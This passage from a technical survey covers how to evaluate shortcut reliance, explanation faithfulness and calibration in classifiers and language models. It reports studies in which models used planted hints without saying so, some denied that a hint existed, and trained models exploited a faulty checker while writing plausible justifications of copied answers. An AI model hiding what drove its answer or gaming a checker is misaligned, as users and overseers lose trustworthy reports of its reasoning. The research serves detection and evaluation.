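Deletion can also miss a cue when another cue is enough to produce the same prediction. If a hypothesis contains two negation words and either is enough to produce "contradiction", deleting one doesn't change the prediction. A tester who deletes them one at a time, and so treats their contributions as independent, would conclude that neither word matters.

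Measuring the drop in probability after deletion can also make an explanation look useless when the model is very confident. Classifiers usually compute an internal score and convert it into a probability between 0 and 1. If deleting the words lowers that score from 1 to −1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27. If it lowers the score from 9 to 7, the probability falls by less than 0.001, even though the words had the same effect on the internal score.

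Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, encountered this problem with detectors of faked face images. The better a detector was at recognising an image generator's output, the closer its probabilities were to 1. A first analysis with deletion curves gave the opposite ranking to every other metric. Biswas then divided each image into 64 patches, removed one patch at a time, and calculated the rank correlation between the patches' importance in the explanation and the actual effects of removing them.

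Ranks don't depend on the size of the effects, so using them corrects for saturation. However, removing one patch at a time misses patches that matter only in combination, and the order of very small effects may be mostly noise. The new measure rose with the detector's accuracy (discussed in a later section). For language models, testers can avoid much of the saturation by measuring the change in the internal score, if it is available.

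### Overlap with a known cue

A tester who knows where the cue is can score an explanation without deleting anything, by comparing the highlighted region with the region of the cue. A common measure is intersection over union, the number of words in both regions divided by the number in at least one. DeYoung and colleagues use it to compare highlights with human marks, and count a match when it exceeds 0.5.

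This measure can be too strict with planted cues. The phrase "and green is not red" has five words, so a highlight that contains only "not" scores 0.2. That highlight would still be perfectly faithful if "not" was the only word that affected the model. A tester should first find out which part of the cue changes the answer.

The bigger risk is that a method highlights the cue whether or not the model uses it. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by training models on images with a cue planted in one class, either a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They compared four attribution methods on models that relied on the cue and on normal models. The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays used to estimate bone age and on photographs of dogs. Each figure is the similarity between the highlight and an ideal highlight that covers only the tag. About 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate,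 and above 0.75 is high.

| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, model relies on the tag | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the highlights matched the tag almost as well for models that ignored it as for models that relied on it. With the plain gradient method, the match was closer for the normal model. A test that reported only the scores for models that relied on the cue would make all four methods look good. Overlap scores therefore need a control model shown not to use the cue. The blurred background was even harder to detect than the tag, and none of the four methods reliably revealed it.

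### Whether people notice an unknown cue

A developer looking for shortcuts usually doesn't know what the cue is. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from shortcut models and normal models on images without the cue. For the tag on hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backprop. They conclude that the explanations don't reveal an unknown cue. By their own scale, though, a similarity below 0.4 is weak, so the explanations from three of the methods did differ. This difference is of little use to a developer who has no normal model for comparison.

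They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only some participants about possible spurious cues. Besides SmoothGrad, the explanations included TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a user-defined concept, and a ranking of the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

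| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Cue-reliant model, not told | Normal model, told | Cue-reliant model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about possible cues rejected the faulty model, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for the others. That conclusion counts only outright rejection as success. Among people who weren't told about possible cues, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model a point lower than the normal one, while those without an explanation rated both the same. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough to stop the model being used. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable, concluding that some explanations may be effective at detecting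 unknown cues.

In a shortcut test, highlights are best used to check a suspected cue. TCAV could detect the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attribution methods. It had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it.

### The hint test

For written reasoning, the most direct method is a hint test. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the reasoning admits using it:

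acknowledgement rate = switches to the hinted answer whose reasoning admits using the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in modern language models in 2023. Text that suggested an answer changed the models' choices, but their reasoning didn't mention it, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts. In later tests, some reasoning models' output denied that the question contained a hint, even though the hint had evidently affected their answers. Anthropic researchers applied the test to reasoning models in 2025 and also found cases where the models' extended reasoning didn't acknowledge the hints they had used.

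*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention a cue that influenced their answer significantly more often than models without such training, but cautioned that this doesn't make them highly faithful in absolute terms. It tested one artificial cue at a time, so a model could pass by naming that cue and leaving out other influences.

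### How many answers the hint test scores

The rate covers only the items on which the hint changed the answer, so a model that rarely changes its answer leaves few items to score. If the model already chose the hinted answer without the hint, the tester can't tell whether the hint mattered. The table shows two invented models, each tested on 1,000 four-option questions with a hint towards an answer the model hadn't chosen.

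| | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the hinted answer | 400 | 20 |
| Switched and admitted using the hint | 100 | 10 |
| Acknowledgement rate | 25% | 50% |
| 95% margin | ±4 points | ±22 points |
| Switched without admitting it | 300 | 10 |

E's true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. But E is clearly the safer model, since an unacknowledged hint changed its answer on only 1% of the questions, compared with 30% for D. E would be safer even if it had never admitted using a hint. A report should give the number of switches as well as the rate.

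A model's answer can vary between runs even without a hint, so some switches to the hinted answer may happen by chance. These affect the results more when there are few switches overall. The tester can estimate their number from switches to the other options. Suppose each model also switched to each of the two remaining options eight times. About eight of its switches to the hinted answer would then be due to chance, and it would be false to attribute those to the hint. Excluding them raises E's rate from 50% to 83%, if all ten admissions were genuine, but raises D's only to 26%. Repeating each question several times with and without the hint would give a better estimate.

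The acknowledgement rate isn't necessarily a good guide to a model's explanations in general, because it counts only items where the model switched its answer. A model is most likely to switch when it was unsure of its first answer, and it may explain the answers it switches to differently from those it could work out itself.

### Deciding what counts as an admission

A model can mention a hint without saying it relied on the hint. For example, "The professor suggests B, but I will check" only mentions the hint, while "I chose B because the professor suggested it" admits relying on it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* used a language model to judge whether each explanation admitted relying on the hint, and the measured admission rates changed with the judge's instructions. The rates changed similarly for all the models, so comparisons between models are more reliable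 than the rates themselves.

The judge can also be badly wrong about individual answers. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the judge used to detect mentions of the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. If 100 explanations mentioned the hint, it would have found 31 and flagged another 55 or so by mistake. The total of 86 is close to 100, so the estimated rate of mentions could look accurate even though most of its flags were wrong.

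The same paper argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove an explanation unfaithful, because the reasoning may just be incomplete. Part of its evidence is faithful@k, a score that counts a set of k sampled responses as a success if any of them is faithful. The score rose sharply with k for hints from a professor but hardly at all for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. According to the paper, this suggests that the hint shapes the reasoning in every run but the model only sometimes mentions it.

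The pattern has a simpler explanation. If each response mentions the hint independently with probability p, the chance of at least one mention in k responses is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten responses raise the chance to 89% if p is 20%, but only to 10% if p is 1%. Different base rates could therefore produce both the steep and the nearly flat curves. A user normally sees one response, so the rate for a single response is more useful.

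Reasoning models produce intermediate reasoning, often hidden from users, before the final answer. Testers need to measure separately how often a model acknowledges a hint in each. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models acknowledged hints more often in the reasoning than in the answer, and that several almost never did so in the answer. It counted acknowledgments using keywords, so the counts indicate only the direction and approximate size of the gap. A tester who reads only the answer may wrongly conclude that the model never mentioned the hint, while one who reads only the reasoning may overestimate what users learn.

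### Confidence that rises too early

A shortcut may also be detectable when the model's reasoning never mentions it. A model that takes the answer from a hint may have high confidence in that answer before it has worked through any of the problem. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* uses this early confidence to detect shortcuts in mathematics and code problems.

In one setting, the prompt contains the professor's answer. In another, researchers train the model on mathematics problems whose question number is also the answer, so it learns to copy the number. In the third, a faulty checker rewards any answer divisible by 5 during training, as well as the right one. The code versions are similar. For example, their faulty checker accepts any solution that contains a "2".

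In the first two settings, a response counts as a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. In the third, a response counts as one if the faulty checker accepts the answer and the proper checker rejects it. These labels are imperfect because a model that could have solved the problem may still have copied the answer, and the test counts that response as faithful.

The method cuts off the reasoning after each step and forces the model to answer. It then measures how concentrated the probabilities of the next token are:

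confidence = Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

This is entropy with the sign reversed, so values closer to zero mean more confidence. If four tokens are equally likely, the value is −1.39. If one token has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is −0.17. The final score is the area under the curve of confidence over the course of the reasoning, and it is high if the model commits to an answer early.

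The table compares this measure with other sources of confidence on mathematics problems, using the model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut response has a higher score than a randomly chosen faithful one.

| Source of confidence | Professor's hint | Question number | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748 | 0.947 | 0.100 |
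| Agreement between eight samples | 0.702 | 0.923 | 0.941 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.763 | 0.406 | 0.475 |
| Concentration of next-token probabilities | 0.784 | 0.874 | 0.904 |

The probability of the correct answer fails with the faulty checker because the shortcut leads to wrong answers there. Stated confidence did worse than chance in the two settings where training had taught the shortcut. The new measure worked in all three settings, although the paper reports its result for the faulty checker as both 0.904 and 0.928. Agreement between samples did slightly better in two of the settings but needs far more computation. On the code problems, the new measure's AUROC was only 0.637 for the professor's hint and about 0.77 for the other settings.

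Reading the reasoning was less effective than the new method. GPT-4o looked for errors or signs of deception in the same model's mathematics answers and had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.73 to 0.91 for the new method. F1 combines precision and recall, and depends on how common shortcuts are. If half the responses were shortcuts, flagging every response would give an F1 score of 0.67. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better.

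The paper also tested two reward models, which score responses during training. On mathematics, the share of accepted responses with right answers was 9.4 points higher than the share with faithful reasoning. On code, the difference was 7.15 points. This suggests the models often accepted a plausible account of a copied answer. Attaching a warning to the responses that the new method had flagged increased the share of faithful responses.

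To use the method, a tester would need the model's token probabilities, and labelled examples of shortcuts to set the threshold. The experiments used models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether it works on much larger ones. The mathematics problems were also deliberately hard. On easy items, such as those in HANS, a model may be confident from the start because it understands the sentences, in which case early confidence would not be evidence of a shortcut.

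## Where the three kinds of score disagree

Accuracy, calibration and explanation scores often lead to different conclusions about the same model. Some of these conflicts follow from how the scores are defined, so a tester can predict them before running the test. Others are claimed on the basis of data, with weaker support than the authors suggest. Two scores can also agree only because one mostly measures what the other does.

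### Rescaling confidence

Temperature scaling, a common way to correct confidence after training, improves calibration without changing a single answer. It divides a classifier's internal scores z by the same number T before converting them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A T above 1 usually lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. The label with the highest score stays the same, so average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap do not change.

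Suppose the invented models A and B from earlier sections choose between two labels. Setting T to 1.7 lowers B's confidence from 95% to 85%, which matches its accuracy, and lowers its ECE from 0.10 to zero. On the even mix of items, setting T to 6.8 lowers A's confidence from 90% to 58% and its ECE from 0.32 to zero. But A is now 40 points overconfident on cue-conflicting items and 40 points underconfident on cue-aligned ones. So a better ECE after rescaling is not evidence that a model relies less on the cue.

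### Calibration and equal scores

A theorem from fairness research, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), describes a deeper conflict. The paper responded to a dispute about software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics had found that its errors differed between black and white defendants, and others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both.

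Suppose a model gives each item a probability of belonging to a "positive" class, and the items fall into two groups. The theorem concerns three conditions:

- In each group, a share v of the items with probability v are positive (calibration within groups).
- Positive items get the same average probability in both groups.
- Negative items get the same average probability in both groups.

All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of positive items. The proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, y the average probability for positive items and x the average for negative ones. Calibration makes the average probability in the group equal to b, so

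b = by + (1 − b)x, and therefore b(1 − y) = (1 − b)x

If x and y are the same in both groups but b differs, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

In a shortcut test, the groups could be NLI pairs with and without full word overlap, and the positive class could be entailment. By McCoy and colleagues' counts, about 89% of the overlapping pairs in MultiNLI's training set are entailments, compared with about a third of the rest. A tester might want a model's entailment probabilities to be calibrated in both groups and, among pairs with the same true label, to have the same average in both groups. Because the groups' entailment rates differ, no imperfect model can meet both demands.

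Calibration on ordinary data can even require a model to use the cue. *Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of 20 training methods on 12 datasets, splits the probability of a label into three factors:

P(label | input) = [P(core | label) / P(core)] × [P(cue | label, core) / P(cue | core)] × P(label)

Here "core" means the features that define the task. The middle factor is 1 only if the cue carries no extra information about the label. The coloured MNIST digits used by Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* illustrate its effect. In their training set, 5% of the red digits and 94% of the green ones were 8s, and the rest were 1s. If a digit's shape gave no information, a calibrated model would put the probability of an 8 at 5% for red and 94% for green. Those values would be badly wrong on the test set, where the association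 was reversed.

Balancing the labels within each group makes the base rates equal, so the theorem no longer applies. HANS is balanced in this way, with entailments making up half of the pairs for each of its three rules. But a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% meets all three conditions on a balanced set, so meeting them doesn't show that the model can do the task. Balancing also changes which probabilities are calibrated. A model that had learned only the cue might give every overlapping pair an 89% probability of entailment, which would be accurate in MultiNLI but 39 points too high in HANS.

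The theorem also applies to confidence in the chosen answer, with cue-aligned and cue-conflicting items as the groups. "Positive" then means that the answer is right, and the base rate is the model's accuracy in the group. Balancing the labels doesn't remove the conflict, which lasts as long as the two accuracies differ. Model C is calibrated in each group, so its right answers get far less confidence on cue-conflicting items than on cue-aligned ones. Model A gives right answers the same confidence in both groups but isn't calibrated in both. Only model B, which is equally accurate in both groups, could meet all three conditions, if its confidence were lowered to 85%. For a shortcut test, calibration within groups is the more useful requirement, because it produces warnings like C's low confidence on cue-conflicting items.

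### The claim that calibrated models use more shortcuts

Bihani and Rayz claim to find a conflict between calibration and robustness in real models. They fine-tuned five language models on eight text classification tasks and estimated how many predictions relied on shortcuts. For each prediction, they used an attribution method called integrated gradients to find the three most influential tokens. They also measured how strongly each token w is associated with each label y in the dataset, using local mutual information (LMI):

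LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

In the paper, a prediction counts as a shortcut if its most influential tokens are also in the top 5% by LMI for the predicted label. The table gives the percentage of such predictions, followed by ECE. The last column, which is not in the paper, gives the correlation between the two across the five models.

| Task | ALBERT | BART | BERT | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | Correlation |
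|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 51.3 / 0.16 | 54.0 / 0.22 | 66.7 / 0.11 | 54.1 / 0.22 | 59.2 / 0.15 | −0.7 |
| Hate | 91.7 / 0.42 | 94.3 / 0.47 | 95.4 / 0.36 | 95.4 / 0.48 | 91.6 / 0.37 | 0.3 |
| Irony | 80.0 / 0.29 | 72.2 / 0.31 | 71.7 / 0.15 | 86.1 / 0.35 | 83.8 / 0.14 | 0.2 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 85.0 / 0.44 | 83.8 / 0.45 | 88.9 / 0.44 | 84.9 / 0.47 | 84.5 / 0.45 | −0.4 |
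| AG News (topics) | 92.1 / 0.01 | 95.9 / 0.01 | 97.2 / 0.01 | 96.5 / 0.01 | 95.5 / 0.01 | None |
| Emotion | 79.4 / 0.08 | 68.5 / 0.04 | 77.6 / 0.09 | 75.1 / 0.03 | 71.4 / 0.11 | 0.2 |
| Sentiment | 84.8 / 0.04 | 76.9 / 0.06 | 80.5 / 0.02 | 75.3 / 0.09 | 72.9 / 0.03 | −0.3 |
| TREC (question types) | 93.6 / 0.05 | 91.2 / 0.02 | 97.4 / 0.39 | 95.2 / 0.03 | 84.5 / 0.11 | 0.4 |

Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. The CoLA results fit, since BERT had the most flagged predictions and the lowest ECE, while DeBERTa had fewer flagged predictions and twice the ECE. But on TREC, BERT had both the most flagged predictions and by far the worst calibration. Across the seven tasks, the correlation between flagged predictions and ECE is negative on three and positive on four. None of these correlations is statistically significant, which with only five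 models would require a strength above about 0.88.

They also compare calibration with the ratio of a model's F1 score to its share of flagged predictions, and treat a low ratio as a sign of heavy reliance on shortcuts. But poor performance also lowers the ratio. On Irony, BERT had the smallest share of flagged predictions but the second-lowest ratio, because its F1 score was only about 39%.

The flagged tokens are also a doubtful measure of shortcuts. One of the paper's examples is "awesome" in "This is awesome!", which is a good reason to call the sentence positive. In AG News, words such as "President" point to the World category, and Bihani and Rayz accept that they can be genuine cues. A better example is a news item about relations between the United States and "oil-rich Venezuela", which a model classified as Business instead of World. Showing that the flagged tokens are generally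 shortcuts would have required test data in which they were absent or misleading.

Some of the ECE values are also suspicious. On SST-2, F1 scores were between 90% and 95%. The task has two labels, so a model's confidence in the label it chooses can't be below 50%. An ECE of 0.44 to 0.47 would mean the models were barely more than 50% confident in almost all their right answers. The calculation may have used the probability of one fixed label instead of the chosen label. On a balanced task, this would give an accurate, confident model an ECE of nearly 0.5. The same error would affect CoLA, which also has two labels and provides the best support for the claim.

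The paper also states that ECE doesn't penalise correct answers given with too little confidence, but its formula for ECE penalises underconfidence and overconfidence alike.

Model A already shows that a low ECE doesn't rule out shortcuts. The study gives little reason to believe the stronger claim that improving calibration makes a model rely more on cues.

### Training against a cue

Experiments that train models to ignore a cue are a better test, because they directly change how much the model relies on it. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) compared three such methods on BERT. Its own method, confidence regularisation, first trains a simple model that sees only the cue. It then trains BERT to give less confident probabilities on examples where the simple model easily predicts the right label. The table gives accuracy on HANS and ECE on ordinary MultiNLI data.

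| Training | HANS accuracy | ECE on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 61.1% | 0.090 |
| Confidence regularisation | 69.1% | 0.054 |
| Product of experts | 69.2% | 0.077 |
| Learned mixin | 64.9% | 0.099 |

Two of the methods improved both scores, and the third improved HANS accuracy but made calibration slightly worse. The paper reports versions of each method trained against two cues but doesn't label the ECE figures by cue, so the two columns may describe different versions. Even so, the results suggest that robustness and calibration can improve together. Confidence regularisation had an advantage on ECE because it directly discourages high confidence.

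Recent work on worst-group accuracy gives only partial evidence about calibration. Delzer and Bender tested Group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group during training. On one version of an artificial dataset of squares, the model got nearly all the minority-group items wrong without Group DRO and about half right with it. Confidence fell, and so did accuracy in some majority groups. In another case, accuracy in the majority groups stayed high but confidence still fell. Lower confidence is an improvement where a model was overconfident, but it could make a model underconfident on items it already got right. To tell which happened, a tester would need the signed gap between confidence and accuracy for each group.

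A method with "calibration" in its name may have nothing to do with confidence scores. Ye and colleagues call the second stage of their method "evidential calibration", but this stage retrains the model's last layer with weights that depend on uncertainty. They judge the method by average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between them. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 73.6%, compared with 22.0% for conventional training, while average accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 90.8%. These scores don't show how confident the model was in its additional errors, which a hospital would also want to know.

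*Change is Hard* includes ECE among its measures and argues that worst-group accuracy alone isn't enough. It also reports that selecting the model version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below the best available, on average. Selecting by the accuracy of the worst class, which requires no labels for the cue, reduced that gap to 1.8 points.

Accuracy can also disagree with evidence from inside the model. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021), every training method improved accuracy on the HANS items where the cue, word overlap, points to the wrong answer. But a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal representations, could extract the cue more easily afterwards. This doesn't show that the model still used the cue, since a model may need to represent word overlap to discount it.

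### Faithfulness scores that measure accuracy

A correlation between two scores is reassuring only if they measure different things. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without step-by-step reasoning. They treated unchanged answers as a sign that the reasoning was unfaithful, because the answer apparently didn't depend on it. In one family of models, the reasoning appeared most faithful at 13 billion parameters and less faithful in both smaller and larger models.

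*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) repeated the test with three open model families on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. It found a similar pattern in some of the families, but the small models had a simpler reason for repeating their answers. The smallest Pythia model strongly favoured particular letters, whatever the question. On one benchmark, it gave the same answer with and without reasoning on every question, and got only 23% right.

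To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the answer options and measured how often the model chose the same letter again, without reasoning. They then divided the original score by this rate:

normalised unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling

After the correction, the small models' high scores fell, but the score was now closely related to accuracy. R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, rose from 0.025 to 0.740. It was 0.862 when the options were in a different order with and without reasoning, which removes the need for the division.

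Part of this relationship is built into the formula. With four options, a model that always chooses A scores 1/1 = 1, and a model that guesses at random scores 0.25/0.25 = 1. A model that always answers correctly scores about 4, because shuffling leaves the right answer on the same letter only a quarter of the time. The corrected score therefore rises as a model gets better at the task.

The original score has a similar problem for accurate models. If a model's accuracy is a₀ without reasoning and a₁ with it, its answers with and without reasoning must match on at least a fraction a₀ + a₁ − 1 of the questions, because both are right on at least that many. The largest Llama 2 model got about 92% of the same benchmark right either way, so its unfaithfulness score had to be at least about 84%, and was in fact 92%. The score can't be low for such a model, even if its reasoning accurately describes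 how it reached each answer.

Bentham and colleagues reject the idea that a more accurate model automatically has less faithful reasoning, and warn against measuring faithfulness by how often answers change. They suggest that large models may have stored the relevant reasoning steps in their parameters and can use them without writing them out. An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need the written reasoning, but doesn't show that the reasoning was false.

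### Right and wrong answers as separate tests

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) extended this criticism from whole models to individual answers. It used FaithCoT-Bench, in which people judged whether the reasoning behind each answer was faithful. The table gives the counts for 1,303 answers from four models.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share unfaithful |
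|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 682 | 107 | 14% |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 233 | 45% |

About 69% of the unfaithful explanations came with wrong answers, so a detector that only finds wrong answers can appear to detect unfaithfulness. The next table shows how well three signals rank unfaithful explanations above faithful ones, measured by AUROC. Step removal deletes a step of the reasoning, measures how much the probability of the answer changes, and treats a small change as a sign of unfaithfulness. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, which had no access to the correct answers.

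| Signal | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step removal | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Language-model judge | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

Knowing only whether an answer was wrong worked about as well as, or better than, every automatic measure except the judge. Step removal did worse than chance, mainly because of its results on right answers. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved a problem can recover the answer when a step is missing, while a made-up justification is more tightly tied to its answer. If so, step removal penalises the models that understand the problem best. The judge's scores also partly reflected whether the answer was wrong, which they predicted with an AUROC of 0.68.

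The human labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people can't see how a model reached its answer. Annotators may also have been more suspicious of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. But step removal also ranked explanations the wrong way round in a separate experiment, where the labels came from hints that changed the model's answers, so human judgement isn't the only evidence of its failure.

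Other scores include accuracy in their definition. *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought* (2024) counts an explanation as unfaithful if wrong reasoning leads to a right answer or right reasoning to a wrong one. An explanation therefore counts as faithful whenever the reasoning and the answer are both right or both wrong, even if the reasoning had nothing to do with the answer. For example, a model that copied the right answer from a hint would still be scored as faithful if it gave correct reasoning.

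Testers should report a faithfulness score with separate results for right and wrong answers, and with the result of a baseline that uses only whether the answer is right. When comparing models, they should also check whether the score still distinguishes between models of similar accuracy.

### Convincing explanations that are unfaithful

Better-written reasoning isn't necessarily more faithful either. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that Agarwal and colleagues restated the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations in 2024. Experiments support this distinction.

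In an example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly answered E to an algebra problem. When given a hint towards the right answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B and never mentioned the hint. A reader would probably rate this explanation highly, and a grader that checked each step would find little wrong with it. An NLI model that measured how well each step followed from the question and the earlier steps had an AUROC of 0.49 for detecting unfaithful explanations, which is no better than chance.

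*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful explanations even without planted hints, in response to naturally worded questions. Some models had systematic biases that their reasoning didn't mention, and some used clearly illogical steps to simplify a problem. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others but still had both faults. The illogical steps are easier to catch than the biases because a careful reader can see them in the text.

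Plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict. Sun and colleagues found the trade-off in highlights, and an accurate model that reasons in a way people recognise could score well on both.

### Reading a disagreement

When the scores conflict, taking one more measurement is usually the most useful response. The table lists common patterns of disagreement, the most likely explanation for each and a way to check it.

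| Pattern | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| High average accuracy, low accuracy on cue-conflicting items | Reliance on the cue, or harder items | The same items with the cue removed |
| High accuracy and low ECE overall, overconfidence on cue-conflicting items | Calibration errors that cancel between groups | The signed gap for each group |
| Low accuracy on cue-conflicting items, with low confidence on them | Reliance on the cue, but with a usable warning | AUROC on a mix of both groups |
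| Equal accuracy in both groups, high ECE | General overconfidence or underconfidence, unrelated to the cue | ECE after temperature scaling |
| Good calibration on ordinary data, poor on label-balanced data | Probabilities that depend on how often the cue goes with each label | Base rates for each value of the cue |
| Better worst-group accuracy after training, lower confidence everywhere | Less reliance on the cue, possibly with new underconfidence | The signed gap before and after training |
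| Convincing explanation, answer that changes with a hint | An unfaithful explanation | Whether the reasoning admits using the hint |
| Wrong answer, explanation that openly relies on the cue | A faithful account of a shortcut | Whether removing the cue changes the answer |
| Faithfulness score that closely follows accuracy | A score that mostly measures accuracy | Separate results for right and wrong answers |

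## What existing test suites report

Few published test suites report accuracy, calibration and explanation scores together. Developers often left one out for practical reasons, for example because companies keep model probabilities private or because labels cost too much. Some of those reasons are weaker now than they were.

### HELM and its successors

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which tested 30 language models on 16 core tasks, such as answering questions about stories and detecting toxic comments. HELM measured accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency, and covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure. It is an example of a large suite that tries to measure more than accuracy, though it wasn't designed to test for shortcuts.

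Liang and colleagues chose HELM's measures by collecting the qualities that AI conferences list as research topics and keeping those they could measure from a model's inputs and outputs alone, including its token probabilities. HELM had no explanation score because they thought interpretability required access to the model's internals and explainability required a model with a particular structure. The reason for excluding explainability is weaker today, because a hint test needs only a model that writes out its reasoning.

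HELM measured calibration using ECE with ten bins, each holding the same number of answers. It also reported selective accuracy, which is the accuracy on the model's most confident answers, as if it had declined to give the rest. Liang and colleagues reported this score for the most confident 10% of answers and as an average over all shares of answers from 0 to 100%.

In the invented test with 900 cue-aligned and 100 cue-conflicting items, the averaged selective accuracy is 90% for model A, 85% for B and about 98% for C. C does best because it is least confident on the cue-conflicting items, so it would decline those. A still scores higher than B because selective accuracy, like average accuracy, depends on the mix of items.

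HELM found no general relationship between accuracy and calibration. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA, with a correlation above 0.8, but had larger calibration errors on HellaSwag, with a correlation above 0.85. Both are multiple-choice tests of common sense, so a tester who ran only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

Liang and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy and calibration also depends on how the prompt presents the task. The prompt format can greatly change accuracy itself. OPT, an open model with 175 billion parameters, scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each answer option had its own prompt, and 30.2% when a single prompt listed all the options after five solved examples. Calibration on one task or prompt format is therefore a poor guide to calibration on a shortcut test.

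### Why HELM dropped most of its measures

HELM's robustness score was the accuracy on the worst of several altered versions of each item, such as versions with typos or different capitalization. Across models, this score correlated very strongly with ordinary accuracy. Part of this correlation follows from how the score is defined, since a model that gets the original item wrong will usually get at least one altered version wrong too. Liang and colleagues also suspected that the result depended partly on their choice of measure.

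There were large exceptions even where the correlation was strong. On NarrativeQA, TNLG v2 had the third-highest accuracy, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% on the altered questions. Changes such as typos also leave most cues in place, so a model that relies on word overlap could pass.

HELM came closest to a shortcut test with its contrast sets, in which a small edit changes the right answer. It had these for only two of its 16 tasks. On one of them, judging whether film reviews are positive, the accuracy of one of the best models fell by more than 8%.

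Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, and Xu, Mai and Liang (2025), in *HELM Capabilities*, then produced simpler versions.

| | HELM (2022) | HELM Lite (2023) | HELM Capabilities (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | ECE and selective accuracy | Dropped | Not included |
| Robustness and fairness | Accuracy on altered inputs, and differences between social groups | Altered inputs dropped | Not included |
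| Ranking of models | Win rate for each measure | Mean win rate | Mean score |

HELM Lite dropped the altered inputs because simple robustness and fairness scores correlated strongly with accuracy. Dropping them is a sensible way to save money when ranking models on general ability, but the correlation would be a bad reason to leave out a shortcut test, which is meant to find models that are accurate on ordinary items and fail on others.

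HELM Lite dropped calibration because outside users couldn't get token probabilities from many newer models. Its developers could have asked the models to state their confidence instead, but Kim and Kang's results show that this measures something different.

The ranking method also changed. A model's mean win rate is how often it scores higher than another model, averaged over the tasks. The developers of HELM Lite preferred this to averaging scores with different units. Xu and colleagues replaced the win rate with an average score because the win rate depends on which models are in the comparison, and because tiny differences in score can reverse the order. (The next section examines both methods.)

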